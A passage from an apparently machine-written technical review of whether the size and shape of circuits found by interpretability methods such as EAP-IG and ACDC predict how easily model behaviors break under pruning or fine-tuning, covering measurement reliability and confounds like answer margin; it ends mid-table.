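Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation method comes close to providing such models. It trains a model to perform a chosen behavior with fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges with EAP-IG, removes the weakest 30%, and trains a LoRA adapter so that the model reproduces the original model's output probabilities using only the edges that are left. If accuracy on the behavior or perplexity on other text worsens too much, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

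Senthil Kumar condensed four behaviors in each of eight models. The condensed circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models at comparable accuracy, and smaller in 30 of the 32 cases. In GPT-2 small, for example, the IOI circuit shrank from 256 edges to 58. In a control that ran the same search without changing any weights, the circuits were on average 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so the training accounts for most of the reduction.

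The effect was also specific to the chosen behavior. After IOI was condensed, an ordinary search typically found an IOI circuit one-sixteenth the previous size, while the circuits for the other three behaviors typically stayed the same size.

Condensed circuits also chose the same answer as the original model in about 96.5% of test cases. Their advantage over ordinary circuits in predicting the original model's errors, described in the previous section, holds only when the circuits are the same size. When the ordinary circuits could keep all the edges they needed, their AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.981, above the condensed circuits' 0.894.

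Senthil Kumar did not test whether a condensed behavior is easier to destroy by fine-tuning or attack. The closest evidence is that condensed models did worse on harder IOI sentences in three of the four model families. But condensation also did some general damage, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 9%, so the smaller circuit may not be why they did worse.

Another test removed single edges from circuits running on their own. Depending on the behavior, between 2.5% and 15% of a condensed circuit's edges were typically essential, meaning that removing one lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. In ordinary circuits, typically none were. Theory predicts this result when training removes alternative routes, but it doesn't show that the whole model has become more fragile. The condensed IOI circuit omits three of the eight backup name movers, for example, but those heads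 are still in the model and might take over if others failed.

Most of the materials for a better experiment already exist. Senthil Kumar trained control models with the same adapter but without removing any edges, which barely changed how concentrated their circuits were. Researchers could fine-tune the condensed and control models on the same new data and compare how quickly the chosen behavior fades. Measuring the three behaviors that weren't condensed as well would show how much of any difference comes from general damage.

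Ordinary fine-tuning can change circuit size too. When Senthil Kumar trained models on the behavior's correct answers, their circuits shrank to about half the original size. A circuit measured before such training may therefore differ from the one the model uses afterward.

### One algorithm in two kinds of circuit

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed a circuit's structure and then measured how well it withstood damage. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Their networks learned addition modulo 31, which works like a clock with 31 hours, so that 20 + 15 = 4. The networks that grokked all learned the same algorithm, which represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and adds the angles.

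How many neurons carry out the algorithm depends on the training method. With Adam, a standard optimizer, some neurons get much smaller gradients than others. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, then outweighs what those neurons learn, and they fade out of use. The researchers prevented this by rescaling each neuron's gradient gⱼ before passing it to Adam:

new gⱼ = (gⱼ / |gⱼ|) × ((1 − β)|gⱼ| + β × average gradient length)

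The direction of the gradient stays the same. If two neurons have gradients of length 1 and 3, setting β to 0.5 changes the lengths to 1.5 and 2.5, and setting it to 1 makes both 2.

They measured concentration by applying the participation ratio to the strengths of the neurons' outgoing weights. With β = 0, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256. With β = 1, it had 254, so the circuit was almost evenly distributed. Accuracy on new sums was 99.8% for the concentrated circuit and 97.6% for the distributed one.

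The researchers then deleted neurons from both networks without retraining them. In the first two rows below, tolerance is the average accuracy as the share of deleted neurons rises from 0 to 80%.

| Neurons deleted | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Tolerance | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Strongest outgoing weights first | Tolerance | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Most damaging first | Neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
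| Weakest outgoing weights first | Share deleted with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Least damaging first | Neurons deleted with accuracy still above 90% | 191 | 160 |

The distributed circuit survived random and targeted deletion better than the concentrated one. The concentrated circuit survived pruning better, because pruning removes the least important neurons first and about 84 of its neurons were nearly unused. Which circuit is more fragile therefore depends on how the neurons to remove are chosen. The result for random deletion differs from that of Albert and colleagues, who found that networks with hubs tolerated random removal well. They measured whether nodes could still reach each other, whereas here removing a neuron also removes part of the computation.

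The difference in the pruning tests persisted in wider networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where both kinds started at 99.8% accuracy, so the distributed network's lower starting accuracy, which left it less room to fall, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the weakest neurons first, they could prune the wider concentrated network to 143 neurons on average, but the distributed one only to 1,692.

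Sager and colleagues also ran a control that the other studies lack. They produced a distributed circuit in a second way, by constraining the outgoing weights directly and leaving the gradients alone, and it tolerated random deletion just as well. The tolerance therefore seems to come from the distribution of the weights rather than from the particular training method.

Dropout also distributed the circuit, but it would have been a worse choice for this experiment because it increased the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. If attention-head dropout similarly widens the margin between refusing and complying, that could explain some of its success against jailbreaks, even if the number of heads involved makes no difference.

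The result is convincing but narrow. The effect of deleting neurons depends largely on how concentrated the circuit's outgoing weights are, so the finding is close to simple arithmetic about parallel routes. The contrast may also be smaller in practice. In a language model with 30 million parameters, about 24% of the MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and the same kind of weight decay, compared with 0.9% after training with AdamW. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient and is common in language-model training.

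Sager and colleagues also trained the addition networks on new operations. A network that started from the concentrated circuit learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 from the distributed circuit and 1,410 from scratch. Much of the advantage came from the nearly unused neurons. When the researchers removed these neurons before the new training, learning subtraction took about 1,200 passes. Neither circuit helped with multiplication, which doesn't use the same frequencies.

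They measured how quickly the networks learned the new operation but not how well the networks could still add afterward, so it is unknown which circuit is more fragile under fine-tuning. If the new task mainly recruits unused neurons, it might leave the addition circuit largely intact. A concentrated circuit could then be more fragile when neurons fail but less fragile under fine-tuning.

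## Whether a circuit's size and shape can be measured reliably

A structural score can forecast fragility only if researchers who measure the same behavior twice get about the same score. Random measurement error weakens correlations. Suppose researchers measure the circuit sizes of many behaviors twice, and the two sets of measurements correlate at 0.5. Even if true size completely determined fragility, measured size would correlate with fragility at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The correlation that Yao and colleagues found between circuit density and forgetting may therefore understate the real link. The choice of method is a separate problem, because it can change which of two behaviors seems to have the larger circuit.

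### Variation between samples and settings

An edge that matters for one sentence may matter much less for another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on each sentence of an indirect object identification (IOI) dataset. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often close to half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), which is faster, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

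Averaging over many sentences reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the average effect, averaging over 100 sentences reduces the typical error to 10% of that effect. But an error of that size can still change the order of edges with similar scores, and therefore which of them end up in the circuit.

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing sentences at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that fits the noun. Two circuits for the same task and model had an average overlap of 0.56, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits with that overlap share about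 72 edges.

The overlap was higher than with resampling when the researchers generated new sentences (0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80). Resampling may lower the overlap because a resampled dataset repeats some sentences and contains only about 63% of the originals.

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings, varying how they estimated each edge's effect, how they combined the estimates across inputs, and what they substituted for an ablated edge's activity. The last three columns give the circuit's size for each task.

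| Estimate | Combined by | Replacement | Greater-than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted activity | 23 | 3 | 18 |
| EAP-IG between activations | Sum | Corrupted activity | 17 | 12 | 24 |
| EAP-IG between inputs | Median | Corrupted activity | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| EAP-IG between inputs | Sum | Average activity | 28 | 7 | 24 |
| EAP-IG between inputs | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 6 | 22 |
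| EAP-IG between inputs | Sum | Corrupted activity | 16 | 7 | 25 |
| Slope at two points only | Sum | Corrupted activity | 16 | 9 | 16 |

For greater-than, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, yet their sizes ranged from 10 to 28. The IOI circuit was the smallest of the three in every row, but the greater-than circuit was larger than the subject-verb circuit in three rows, smaller in three and equal in one. The settings therefore determine which of those two behaviors appears to have the larger circuit.

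These circuits may be less stable than those in other studies because many of them are too small to reproduce the behavior. The outputs of the IOI and subject-verb circuits in the table didn't match the full model's on 69% to 82% of inputs. A search that kept adding edges until the circuit reproduced the behavior might find more stable circuits.

### Different circuits that work equally well

A search can also give different results because the model contains more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name every time with all edges outside it set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

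Chen and colleagues got similar results on eight other sets of test sentences, mostly about grammar, where pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. The penalty wasn't needed to get different circuits. In 20 IOI searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits had 987 edges on average, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

They also give a mathematical argument for why such alternatives exist. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, whichever other connections are present. A circuit's output is then the sum of its connections' contributions. A model with 30 connections has about 30 million possible circuits of ten connections each. If their sums could take only 1,000 distinguishable values, at least 30,000 circuits would share the same value. A large enough group of such circuits must include two that have few connections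 in common. The small differences between their scores don't change any answers if the right answer leads by a wide enough margin.

This counting argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but the theorem only assumes that they agree with the full model. The argument also stops guaranteeing a match once there are enough test sentences, because each sentence increases the number of possible results. The proof treats each head and MLP as one connection, so GPT-2 small has 156 connections and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. If each sentence allows ten distinguishable scores, 50 sentences allow 10⁵⁰ combinations, which is more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to match on all 50 sentences. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

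Alternative circuits are not necessarily backups. When the researchers removed only the first IOI circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or edges outside the second circuit may interfere with it when they are active. The number of separate circuits a search can find therefore does not measure whether the behavior survives damage, which is the kind of redundancy that matters for fragility.

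Circuit size can vary, as can the choice of edges. Chen and colleagues examined the edges that many IOI circuits had in common and found a path of three edges that gives the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. A researcher who accepted that accuracy would report three edges, while one who wanted near-perfect accuracy might report a thousand.

The type of ablation also affects the measured size of a circuit. A widely used method called ACDC removes an edge whenever doing so changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. ACDC's IOI circuits had 353 edges on average when corrupted activity replaced the removed edges. When Chen and colleagues used zeros instead and kept the same threshold, the average was 2,195, although these larger circuits were slightly less accurate.

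Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behavior makes the result more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran the edge-pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues with two different requirements. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to favor the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The average size also rose, from 320 to 499 edges. The stricter requirement leaves fewer circuits to choose from, but it may also add edges that have little to do with choosing between the names.

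### Circuits that change with the words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the choice of words affects the circuit when the task stays the same. In their task, a model receives a series of unrelated words, followed by the opening words again, and must predict the word that came next the first time. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a condition that mixed all four. For each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition, each from a new set of words.

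Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. The average overlap between circuits from the same band was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. In the largest model, just 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.

The circuits from each band also did the same job, since each worked about equally well on the words used to extract the others. To compare bands, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions together performed almost as well as the complete circuits.

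A control experiment suggests that the method would have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six models, direct ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different components. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, which also did not improve performance on each other's rule.

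Word frequency had a modest effect on circuit size, and the direction of the effect varied. In the copying task, rare words produced larger circuits in the four bigger models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the circuit contained 4.9% of all edges for the rarest band of words and 4.1% for the most common. When the researchers repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, the five models showed no consistent trend. In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit had 92 edges for the rarest nouns and 109 for the most common.

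Both differences are about a fifth, so a gap of that size between two behaviors might reflect only the words in the test sentences. The threshold had a much greater effect, since moving to the next one tested changed circuit size by a factor of two or three.

They also compared search methods. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy on the copying task. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%, and EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half. Circuit sizes from studies that use different search methods therefore can't be compared directly.

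The results also depend on whether researchers test only the selected edges or the components they come from. Some studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selects any of them. For the edges shared by all conditions, this raised measured accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can seem small and faithful only because the test includes many edges that aren't counted in its size.

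### One task with several mechanisms

In the copying task, circuits that looked different did the same thing. A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which a model reads what several boxes contain and must name the contents of one. They then used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

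| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's problems, so the model seems to solve the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture worked on both, but its size and faithfulness would not reveal that it had combined two mechanisms. Comparing its edges with those of the single-task circuits does reveal this, since 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

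Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They created 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI, or asking about a different box. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants by testing each variant's circuit on the other variant in the pair. Both circuits remained faithful in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

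Overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that two circuits work differently, and the only reliable test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs.

Some parts of a behavior may be more fragile than others. For example, a model might use different mechanisms to refuse requests about weapons and requests about fraud, and fine-tuning might damage only one of them. If researchers look for a single circuit using a mixture of both kinds of request, the size they measure might not be accurate for either kind.

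As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by their edge scores before searching for circuits. Grouping always separated inputs from different tasks, and it largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method works best when the mechanisms are clearly different.

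### Circuits that different tasks share

A circuit that researchers can find repeatedly may still describe the model in general rather than one behavior. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colors, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They then repeated this with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs, and with a second scoring method, RelP, alongside EAP-IG.

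| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but they were hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating a neuron circuit mainly harmed its own task, but few neurons recurred across that task's examples. Sparse autoencoder features, which were tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

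Shared components explain why component circuits are so unspecific. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. When Li and Subramani divided pairs of circuits into shared and unshared parts, ablating the shared part caused the greatest loss of accuracy on every task except addition. Ablating an unshared part usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own, but ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

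The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

If most of a circuit serves every task, its size and most central node will be similar for every behavior and can't explain why one behavior breaks before another. A score based on shared components, such as the hub neurons that Zheng and colleagues found, might still help compare whole models. To compare behaviors, researchers could first exclude the shared components, as Wei and colleagues did with weights that matter for both refusals and ordinary instructions. But for most tasks in Li and Subramani's study, the components that remained after this step weren't specific to the task either.

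### Ties and small samples

Some apparent agreement between circuits comes from how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with a sparse one, in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuits had an average overlap of 0.67, which suggests that the two models use mostly the same heads.

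But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by choosing heads in numerical order. Both models number their heads the same way, so this tended to select the same ones. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

A high overlap between circuits can also be barely above chance. Two extractions of a circuit from the same sparse model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 in their ten highest-scoring groups of connections, but random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap is therefore informative only when compared with the value expected by chance.

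Small samples can make a circuit seem smaller than it is. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, define circuit size so that it can be measured exactly. They replace the outputs of a set of attention heads with the outputs of the same heads on another sentence, and count how often the model then gives the answer that fits the other sentence. The circuit's size is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more often than a threshold, such as 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small and five similar models, they tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of IOI sentences, which let them compare estimates from smaller samples with the true sizes.

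Suppose the best set of three heads succeeds 89% of the time, so the claim that three heads are enough is false. In about a third of samples of 100 prompts, that set will still succeed more than 90 times and pass. If several other sets come just as close, the chance that at least one passes is higher. He et al. found that using estimates from 100 prompts led to accepting false claims of this kind 38% of the time. This figure applies only when the best set narrowly misses the threshold, and clearly false claims are much easier to reject.

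Some variation in circuit size comes from real differences between models rather than measurement error. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. The models were about equally accurate at one task, but some needed one attention head for it, some needed two, and some needed at least three. Even a perfect measurement of circuit size in one model may therefore not apply to another model trained the same way with a different seed.

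### Guarantees about circuits

He et al. propose certificates that limit how often a researcher accepts a false claim about a circuit. The researcher keeps testing until the results are at least 20 times as probable under an average of all possible mechanisms as under any mechanism that would make the claim false. The researcher then accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however long the testing continues.

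They also prove how much testing this requires. If α is the accepted error rate and D is the information that each test provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, the average number of tests is at least

ln(1/α) / D

If a set of heads succeeds 95% of the time, showing at the 5% error level that its success rate exceeds 90% takes at least about 180 tests on average. If it succeeds 91% of the time, the minimum is about 5,200. Establishing a circuit's size therefore takes many tests when the success rate is close to the threshold, and a researcher can estimate how many in advance.

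He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For about nine in ten claims, the number of tests needed fell within the range they had predicted. In two of these models, which both recalled a set of facts perfectly, they certified that one circuit had exactly two attention heads and the other had three.

A certificate protects only against errors from limited testing. It applies to one threshold, one type of intervention, one set of candidate heads and one source of prompts, and changing any of these could give a different size that is equally well certified. The method in *Certified Circuits* leaves out components that a search can't select reliably, but an edge selected only some of the time may still belong to a real alternative route.

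### Which measures repeat best

The best evidence that circuit size can be measured repeatably comes from Sheng and Fu's proof models. They compared three training conditions by the average share of nodes in a circuit, using three definitions of a circuit. For the smallest kind of circuit, they ran the whole search twice. For the other two, they changed how the graph represents the inputs to attention heads. The three conditions ranked in the same order in both versions under every definition, and the average shares in the main comparison differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between versions.

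Each condition's average covers 15 models, which removes much of the noise in a single circuit. The conditions also differed greatly in accuracy, so they may have been easy to tell apart. Even two random orderings of three conditions would match one time in six. The result supports comparing average circuit sizes between groups of models, but a developer ranking the behaviors of one model has no such average.

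Sheng and Fu also varied how much the circuit was allowed to raise the model's loss. At every limit, the two ways of drawing the graph put the conditions in the same order. But that order changed between the two strictest limits, just as the faithfulness threshold changed Elimadi's comparison of robust and ordinary models. This is a good reason to report circuit size as a curve over many levels of faithfulness. The curves would show whether one behavior needs more edges than another at every level or only at some. The area under the curve, which Mueller and colleagues report, doesn't show this. Researchers would still need a separate curve for each type of ablation and each search method.

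A circuit's individual edges are its least repeatable feature, since they change with the sample, the settings and the random starting point. This is a problem for scores that compare edges directly, such as the Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty of Cheng and colleagues. Their scores stayed fairly similar when they changed the unlearning method, but they used EAP-IG to find the circuits both times. Large components recur much more reliably, but mostly because the same MLPs appear in the circuits of every task.

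Researchers can calculate concentration from the scores of all edges without choosing a cutoff, but noise can then distort it. Suppose one edge has an effect of 10 and 1,000 others have no effect, but measurement error gives each of those a score of 0.1. The true participation ratio is 1, but the measured one is (10 + 100)² / (100 + 10) = 110. A behavior that depends on one edge therefore seems to depend on 110. Measuring the loss from ablating the top component is less sensitive to this kind of error, but it misses hidden backups.

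Density, centrality and modularity depend on which edges the search selects, so they could be as unstable as the edges. They could also be steadier, because two circuits with different edges can have the same overall shape. None of these studies directly tests how consistent these measures are across searches. Yao and colleagues could test this on the 500 concepts they have already analyzed, by finding each circuit again with new prompts and a second search method and correlating the two sets of densities.

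## Other explanations for a link between structure and fragility

Even if researchers could measure circuits perfectly, a correlation between structure and fragility could arise because something else about a behavior both shapes its circuit and determines how easily the behavior breaks. The correlation could also come from the choice of models or score, or from the way researchers measure damage.

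### Weakly held behaviors

One obvious alternative is the behavior's starting margin, which is how far the right answer leads its closest rival before anyone disturbs the model. Further training shifts the scores of all possible answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives the condition for forgetting a fact:

δ(rival) − δ(right answer) > m

Here m is the starting margin and each δ is the change in an answer's score. Suppose there is one rival, and the difference on the left is normally distributed across facts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By this calculation, which does not involve circuits, the model forgets 16% of the facts with a margin of 1 but only about 0.1% of those with a margin of 3.

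A small margin can also make a circuit look large. Researchers measure faithfulness relative to the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, and this gap equals the margin if the corrupted input makes both answers equally likely. A circuit that scores 0.4 below the full model has a faithfulness of 0.90 if the gap is 4, but 0.60 if the gap is 1. To reach the same faithfulness, researchers have to add more edges when the gap is small. Behaviors with small margins may therefore have larger circuits and also fail sooner, even if circuit size has no effect on fragility.

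A partial correlation can test for this. It measures how strongly two quantities are still related after subtracting what a third predicts about each. Suppose that circuit size and fragility have a correlation of 0.5 across many behaviors. Suppose also that each has a correlation of −0.7 with margin, since behaviors with wide margins have smaller circuits and lose less. The partial correlation is

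(0.5 − (−0.7) × (−0.7)) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02

Size alone accounts for 25% of the variation in fragility and margin alone for 49%, but the two together account for only 49.02%, so size adds almost nothing once margin is taken into account.

This method removes only part of margin's influence if researchers measure margin imprecisely. In the example, if two measurements of margin had a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation would be about 0.18, although the true value is 0.02. The method can also remove too much, because structure may produce the margin. If several parallel routes each add to the right answer's score, redundancy widens the margin, and controlling for margin hides a real effect of redundancy.

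It hardly matters for forecasting which of these explanations is true. A developer can calculate the margin from the model's outputs with almost no effort, so a circuit score isn't worth computing unless it improves the forecast. The answer matters more to a developer who wants to protect a behavior by changing its circuit. Finding it would require experiments that change the structure while keeping the margin the same.

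*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tests how well margin predicts forgetting. Su and Zhang fine-tuned five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and checked whether the models kept 64 earlier facts. For each combination of model, facts, learning rate and random seed, they usually repeated the fine-tuning 32 times, with the examples in a different order each time.

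One of their rules needs only a single trial run. It predicts that the model will forget a fact in at most 5% of further runs if the right answer stays about twice as probable as its closest rival throughout the trial. In 71 new conditions, no fact that passed this test was forgotten significantly more often than predicted. But only 12% of eligible facts passed, and the model still remembered the others about 97% of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fact is fragile.

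Su and Zhang did better by also measuring how a fact responds to changes in the weights. They changed the weights slightly at several points in the trial run and recorded how much the effect on the margin varied. For 31% of the facts, this variation was too small to eliminate the margin, and these facts survived all 44,976 tests across the study. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing part of the data, but a stricter rule based on it also held in 43 later conditions. Neither rule uses circuits, so a structural score would have to add predictive information beyond both.

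### Difficulty and exposure during training

Difficult tasks may require more steps, which makes their circuits larger, and may also leave the model less certain of its answers. If so, comparing the addition of long numbers with the copying of a single word would show a link between circuit size and fragility even if size itself had no effect. Matching the two tasks on accuracy isn't enough to rule this out, because a model can answer every question in both correctly but be much less certain of its answers in one.

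How often and when the relevant material appeared in a model's training is harder to control for. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* first trained small language models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in some cases with music data mixed in. It then trained all of them on the music data alone until they stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. Just before the chemistry training, the models predicted the music data about equally well. Afterward, the models trained on more music data in the first stage had forgotten less of it.

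In a second comparison, every model saw the music data once in total. Moving more of it into the first stage made the model worse on music just before the chemistry training but better after it. A forecast based on starting loss would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

Exposure may affect circuits too, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found slightly larger circuits for copying rare words than for copying common ones. Behaviors that rely on rare material could therefore have larger circuits and also be lost sooner, even when they start at the same performance as other behaviors. Researchers can avoid this confound by teaching a model invented facts and controlling how often and when it sees each one.

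### Many models, few independent cases

Models also differ in ways other than circuit structure, which complicates comparisons between them. Venkatesh found that circuits are generally more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Suppose five models from one family have concentrated circuits and lose about 60% of their refusals after fine-tuning, while five from another have spread-out circuits and lose about 20%. Concentration and fragility would be almost perfectly correlated across the ten models, even if they were unrelated within each family. The first family's developer may have done less safety training. Differences in depth can have a similar effect, because deeper models have more possible edges.

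Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The largest pools that Peng and colleagues used had 144 image classifiers, but these came from six starting points, each trained with 24 combinations of settings. The 48 models that Banerjee and colleagues tested share four architectures and four training methods.

A standard approximation gives the number of independent models that such a pool is worth:

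effective number = n / (1 + (g − 1) × a × b)

Here n is the number of models, g is the number in each group, and a and b are the shares of the variation in the score and in the outcome that are between groups. Suppose the 48 models form four groups of 12, one for each training method, and both shares are 0.8. The 48 models then provide about as much evidence as six independent models. With 48 independent models, any correlation above 0.28 is significant at the usual 5% level, but with six it has to exceed 0.81. The best version of the Circuit Alignment Score, with a correlation of 0.88, would still be significant, but the random-walk version, with 0.75, would not.

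Banerjee and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Among models with the same training method, the rank correlation between score and accuracy was still 0.89 to 0.96, and it was similarly high among models with the same architecture. However, each comparison holds only one of these factors constant, so the other could explain the correlation. The researchers could control for both by ranking the models within each of the 16 groups of three that share a training method and architecture, then pooling the results. Their significance test shuffled the data only ten times, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

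Samples within one model can also depend on each other. Cheng and colleagues report p-values of 10⁻¹³ or less for the difference between their hard set and the standard one, but many of the questions concern the same invented authors. If difficulty depends on the author, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of authors than on the number of questions.

### Choices made after seeing the results

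Researchers studying circuit structure can choose among many measures, layers, thresholds and search methods. If they test 20 independent scores that have no real link with fragility, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 64%. Scores computed from the same circuits are usually related, which lowers this figure, but the best of many scores will still tend to look more predictive than it is.

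One version of the Dependency Depth Bias shows how much such a choice can matter. Peng and colleagues tried five cutoffs for separating shallow layers from deep ones. With a cutoff of 0.3, the score accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar images, compared with 47% at 0.2 and 49% at 0.4. For another version of the score, the best cutoff was 0.1. They recommend using the cutoff that works best, but they identified it using the same accuracies that the score is meant to predict, so a peak this narrow may be partly luck.

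The choice of summary measure can also change the conclusion. In Elimadi's comparison, the robust version of GPT-2 small needed fewer edges than the ordinary one to reach 90% faithfulness, but the ordinary version scored better on area under the faithfulness curve, at 0.87 compared with 0.60.

Su and Zhang show that a rule fitted to past results can do badly on new ones. They had a simple forecast that failed in some conditions, and wanted to know in advance when to trust it. In their earlier data, it failed only in conditions where the typical margin was at most 29.1 times its expected variation. They therefore decided to trust the forecast when this ratio was at least 30, and to use a more cautious one otherwise. The rule had no failures in 41 earlier conditions. In 31 new ones it failed five times, one more than they had decided to allow, at ratios between 32 and 56.

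Five of their other predictions, all registered before they saw the data, also failed. The predictions relied on an approximation of how small weight changes affect margins. This approximation was almost perfect on small changes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But in the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. Circuit scores have the same problem, because researchers compute them on the undisturbed model and use them to predict the effects of large changes.

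### When the measured damage depends on the test

Measurements of fragility can also be unreliable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA, using five harmless datasets and four combinations of settings. They gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classified as harmful. For each dataset, the table uses the version of the model that was most accurate on the new task.

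| Model | Before fine-tuning | Math problems | Science questions with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
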